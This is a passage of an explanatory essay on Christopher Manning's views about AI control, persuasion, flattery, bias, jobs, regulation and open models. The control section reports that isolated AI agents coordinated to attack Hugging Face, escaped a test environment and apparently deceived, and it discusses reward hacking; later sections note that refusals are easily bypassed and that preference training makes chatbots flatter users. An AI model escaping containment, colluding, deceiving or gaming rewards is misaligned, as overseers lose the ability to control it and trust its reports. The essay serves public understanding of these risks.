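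### Would people stay in control?

Manning has one argument that doesn't depend on AI being weak. On his February 2025 slides, he granted that agents bring new risks, because accidents and misuse become more likely as AI systems act more independently and connect to more things. But he added that people have long experience of controlling companies and countries, which are "far more powerful than any single person". He also expected AI to help with what he called the real risks to humanity, such as climate change and pandemics.

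The comparison with corporations and states is a good argument against the idea that nobody can ever control something stronger than themselves. But corporations and states are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go to prison, and who need sleep. Control over nation states has not been very reliable either, as two world wars show. And Manning's longest-standing fear is what powerful people and organizations will do with AI, which makes organizations an awkward example to reassure people with.

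In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other had worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* records how some of Manning's Stanford colleagues reacted in September. The computer scientist Diyi Yang said that researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a good score without doing what its designers wanted. But the coordination of hundreds of agents over an extended period seemed new to Yang. The political scientist Rob Reich was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception, and saw "genuine cause for concern".

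In April, the Latent Space hosts asked Manning whether Moonlake's approach would make reward hacking harder. He said not necessarily, because a system can exploit a badly specified reward in any kind of simulated world. He didn't think that was "really being solved".

The attack was far from a takeover and involved no superintelligence. The agents got out of a test environment without needing to learn as children do or to understand how solid objects move. Most of the AI limitations Manning lists would not have stopped them, so his reasons for thinking that superintelligence is far away give only limited reassurance about losing control of less capable AI.

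## Which harms does he take seriously, and what regulation does he want?

Manning worries much more about what people will do with AI that works as intended than about AI that turns on its makers. He listed such harms in a May 2023 interview with Russ Altman and added several in his April 2025 talk in Singapore, which is known from a listener's notes.

### Cheap persuasion

When Altman asked what could go wrong, Manning began with advertising. He said that for about a century, businesses and politicians have paid writers fairly large sums for text that gets people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. He expected language models to do this work a hundred times more cheaply. He also expected them to do it better, because engineers can keep tuning a model and tailor it to one person. His example, in Stanford Engineering's transcript, was a model "especially good at persuading Russ Altman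 who to vote for".

The fall in the price of writing matters mostly for text that is different for each reader. Suppose a campaign wants to send a different letter to each of 100,000 undecided voters. If a writer charges $20 a letter, the writing costs $2 million. At a hundredth of that price it costs $20,000, which even a small campaign might afford. But a campaign that sends everyone the same letter pays for only one, so cheaper writing saves it almost nothing.

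A campaign also has to get people to read what it writes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran two survey experiments with 10,417 people and found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching voters, they estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary methods. That would cut costs by roughly a quarter to a half, far less than a hundredfold.

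Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested whether fitting the message to the person helps persuade them, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements, talk with one of 19 language models, then rate the statements again. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

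To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on data that also included facts such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 of a point on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

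So support is weakest for the part of Manning's warning that depends most on cheap writing, a separate message for each voter. He was right about tuning, though. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would change a person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which at least matched one version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. We also can't learn much from the experiment about an assistant that has read someone's email for years, which would have far more information about that person than a few survey answers provide.

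Manning's next worry was disinformation from governments and large companies. In the same experiments, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Under the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But when the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to, just by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

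Getting someone to act is harder than changing their opinion on a survey. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one of two studies and 19.7 points more likely in the other. Most of this effect came from people who already supported the cause. This is closer to getting supporters to vote than to changing minds, but turnout can still decide an election.

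Both teams paid their participants, but few voters will spend several minutes discussing tax policy with a chatbot without being paid. They also tested only text conversations. In his 2024 lecture to Stanford students, Manning suggested that fake audio and video might be the greater concern, because they are more persuasive and more likely to go viral.

### False answers, flattery and bias

In the Singapore talk, Manning added two harms that can occur without a bad actor. One is false answers from legal research tools, which he had studied with Stanford colleagues. These tools search a library of real documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. This should prevent invention, but the model can still misread a case. On slides from late 2024, Manning showed generated text that called a federal policy on broadcast swearing "arbitrary and capricious", when the Supreme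 Court had found the opposite. Someone who can't afford a lawyer probably wouldn't notice the error, though a specialist would.

The other harm is flattery. When people compare answers for a chatbot's training, they tend to choose the one that agrees with them, even if it is false. Training on those choices makes the chatbot more likely to agree with people. According to the notes, Manning also described a training method that rewards factual accuracy instead, which consistently cut false statements by more than half. Engineers can evidently reduce this problem, if companies are willing to sell a chatbot that disagrees with its customers.

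He traced bias to the training text. He told Altman that powerful people write more of it and reach more readers, so models don't represent everyone equally. He added on later slides that standard training methods magnify the biases in the data. In 2023 he was especially worried that nearly everybody might come to use the same few models.

A made-up example shows why that would be worse than ordinary bias. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in five, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and make the same mistakes, they all reject the same one in five good applicants.

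### Jobs and wealth

According to the notes, Manning said in Singapore that researchers should be very concerned about AI making society unstable, and that they discuss this less than any other risk. He expected some people to lose their jobs and take a long time to find new ones, and a growing share of income to go to owners of capital. In the short run he feared populist uprisings and violence.

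He based the part about wealth on the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argues that wealth concentrates when *r*, the yearly return on capital, exceeds *g*, the growth rate of the economy. If *r* is 5% and *g* is 2%, a family that reinvests all its returns multiplies its fortune by about 4.3 (1.05³⁰) in thirty years, while wages that keep pace with the economy multiply by about 1.8 (1.02³⁰). Relative to wages, the fortune becomes about 2.4 times as large.

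Manning argued that AI raises *r* because owners can use it to replace workers and other things they pay for. If *r* rises to 7%, the fortune ends up 4.2 times as large relative to wages after thirty years. But AI should also raise *g*. On his February 2025 slides, Manning cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 7% to world output over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year. If that lifted growth from 2% to 2.7% for the full thirty years, the fortune would end up only 3.4 times as large. The gap between *r* and *g* also concentrates wealth only if the rich save enough. A family that earns 5% on its fortune and spends three fifths of those earnings grows the fortune by 2% a year, no faster than the economy.

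Manning sounded less certain on his own slides than in the listener's notes. In February 2025 he wrote that language models "might" cause large-scale job loss, but that this is hard to predict and people have claimed the same for hundreds of years. The year before, he showed his students a 1961 *Time* magazine passage about automation destroying unskilled workers' jobs.

The best recent evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

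Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace (89% of its old level instead of 110%). A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%. Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissals, and it was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

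Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025. Some of the gap between occupations predates ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks after adjusting for education. It is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge all this and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to replace beginners, though it doesn't yet look like the mass unemployment that might cause an uprising. The study tracks employment and base pay, which has barely reacted. It doesn't track the income of people who own shares, so it doesn't test the part of Manning's argument that relies on Piketty.

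### Rules on uses, and when to make them

Manning told Altman that there was "just no doubt" that society must do more to "regulate what kinds of things are and aren't okay". He complained that the discussion was not fast or focused enough, and that most members of Congress barely understood social media, let alone language models.

The Australian Financial Review's *This Aussie Professor is an AI Legend. ChatGPT Shocked Even Him* seems to conflict with the podcast. According to a summary on the website of AIX Ventures, an investment firm, he warned that generative AI would inevitably bring a boom in misinformation but cautioned regulators against acting too early and stifling innovation. The summary is undated and doesn't quote him. The headline shows that the article followed ChatGPT's release, but it could have come out before or after the podcast, so the two sources can't show that he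 changed his mind.

His statements on regulation are consistent if he wants rules on how people use AI, made once lawmakers understand it. Such rules might require campaigns to disclose their chatbots, or hold a law firm responsible for cases its software invents. Rules on the models themselves might instead require a company to get a licence before training a very large one. In late 2024 he wrote on a slide that "we need regulation and responsible action by companies and individuals" so that people use the technology wisely, which fits rules on use better.

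The notes from Singapore also support this. Manning said that people can easily get around a model's refusals and that models might never be completely safe. He didn't think this mattered as long as ordinary users seldom saw harmful material, because he thought harm should mostly be controlled downstream of the model. That standard is sensible for offensive text but works badly for instructions on making a weapon, where the danger comes from a few determined people.

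On another of the 2024 slides, he compared AI to a dog, which is valuable and mostly safe even though nobody can fully control it. The law holds owners responsible when their dogs bite, and he seems to want similar treatment for AI. But some countries also ban particular breeds, because fining an owner after an attack does little to help the victim. People who fear extinction want controls on AI before release for the same reason.

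The evidence that he prefers regulating how AI is used is fairly good, because he has expressed this view on several occasions and some of the evidence is in his own words. The evidence for his caution about timing is a single paraphrase, and that caution is somewhat at odds with his complaint that the discussion was moving too slowly. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on any particular bill. His slides cite one law, a California act from 2024, but only for its definition of artificial intelligence.

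### Open research and open models

Manning has been more specific about what governments should pay for. DeepSeek-R1, the model in his palindrome example, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. He drew policy lessons from it in his February 2025 slides, where he wrote that American companies were at most six months ahead and that US policy alone could not determine who controls AI. He thought the US would be more likely to keep its lead by supporting universities, engineers and open software than by trying to "lock up" the best AI in a few companies.

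He and three Stanford colleagues developed the point about universities in Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025). They argue that modern AI grew out of openly shared methods, data and code, and that companies that benefited from this now publish much less. Universities can't easily fill the gap because they lack the computers, data and software engineers. They therefore call for research centres on several continents that share all of these, and warn of "concentrated commercial power".

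Manning also co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*, a December 2025 policy brief from DigiChina and Stanford HAI on Chinese open-weight models and their global spread, with four others. According to The Decoder, the brief found that 63% of the new adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. If American companies stopped releasing open models, developers would still have plenty to choose from, and a licensing system limited to American companies wouldn't cover any of the Chinese ones.

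Open models partly address Manning's worry from 2023 about a few companies dominating. They do less about bias, since thousands of adapted models can inherit the same faults from a few originals. They also make his first worry harder to deal with, because a company can't switch off a model that people have already downloaded, and the small model that became so persuasive in the British experiments was an open one. Whether openness is worth this depends on how bad the worst misuse could be. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe very low, as Manning appears to, can accept irreversible releases much more easily than someone who puts it at 10%.

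### His commercial interests

Manning is a partner at AIX Ventures, according to the firm's *Content Hub*. A headline on the firm's site, next to its notice of the Australian Financial Review's *The Big AI Conundrum*, puts its second fund at $202 million. His startup, Moonlake, also gives him a stake in how people see AI. Investors in young AI companies generally gain from light regulation and from free models to build on. Manning has recommended free models and, if the newspaper summary is right, patience from regulators.

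This matters because a financial interest affects how strongly his opinion counts as evidence. Suppose a neutral expert would call early regulation harmful 80% of the time if it is harmful and 20% of the time if it isn't. A listener who starts out undecided should become 80% confident that it is harmful after hearing the expert say so. If an investor would say so 90% of the time if it is harmful and 60% of the time if it isn't, the same listener should become only 60% confident.

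Manning's investments in AI are a reason to discount claims that people accept on his authority, such as his forecast that no singularity will come this decade or next, but not arguments they can check for themselves. For example, anyone can count the Chinese models on Hugging Face. Some of his warnings also go against his interest, since an investor in AI has little to gain by saying that AI will spread misinformation and make the rich richer.
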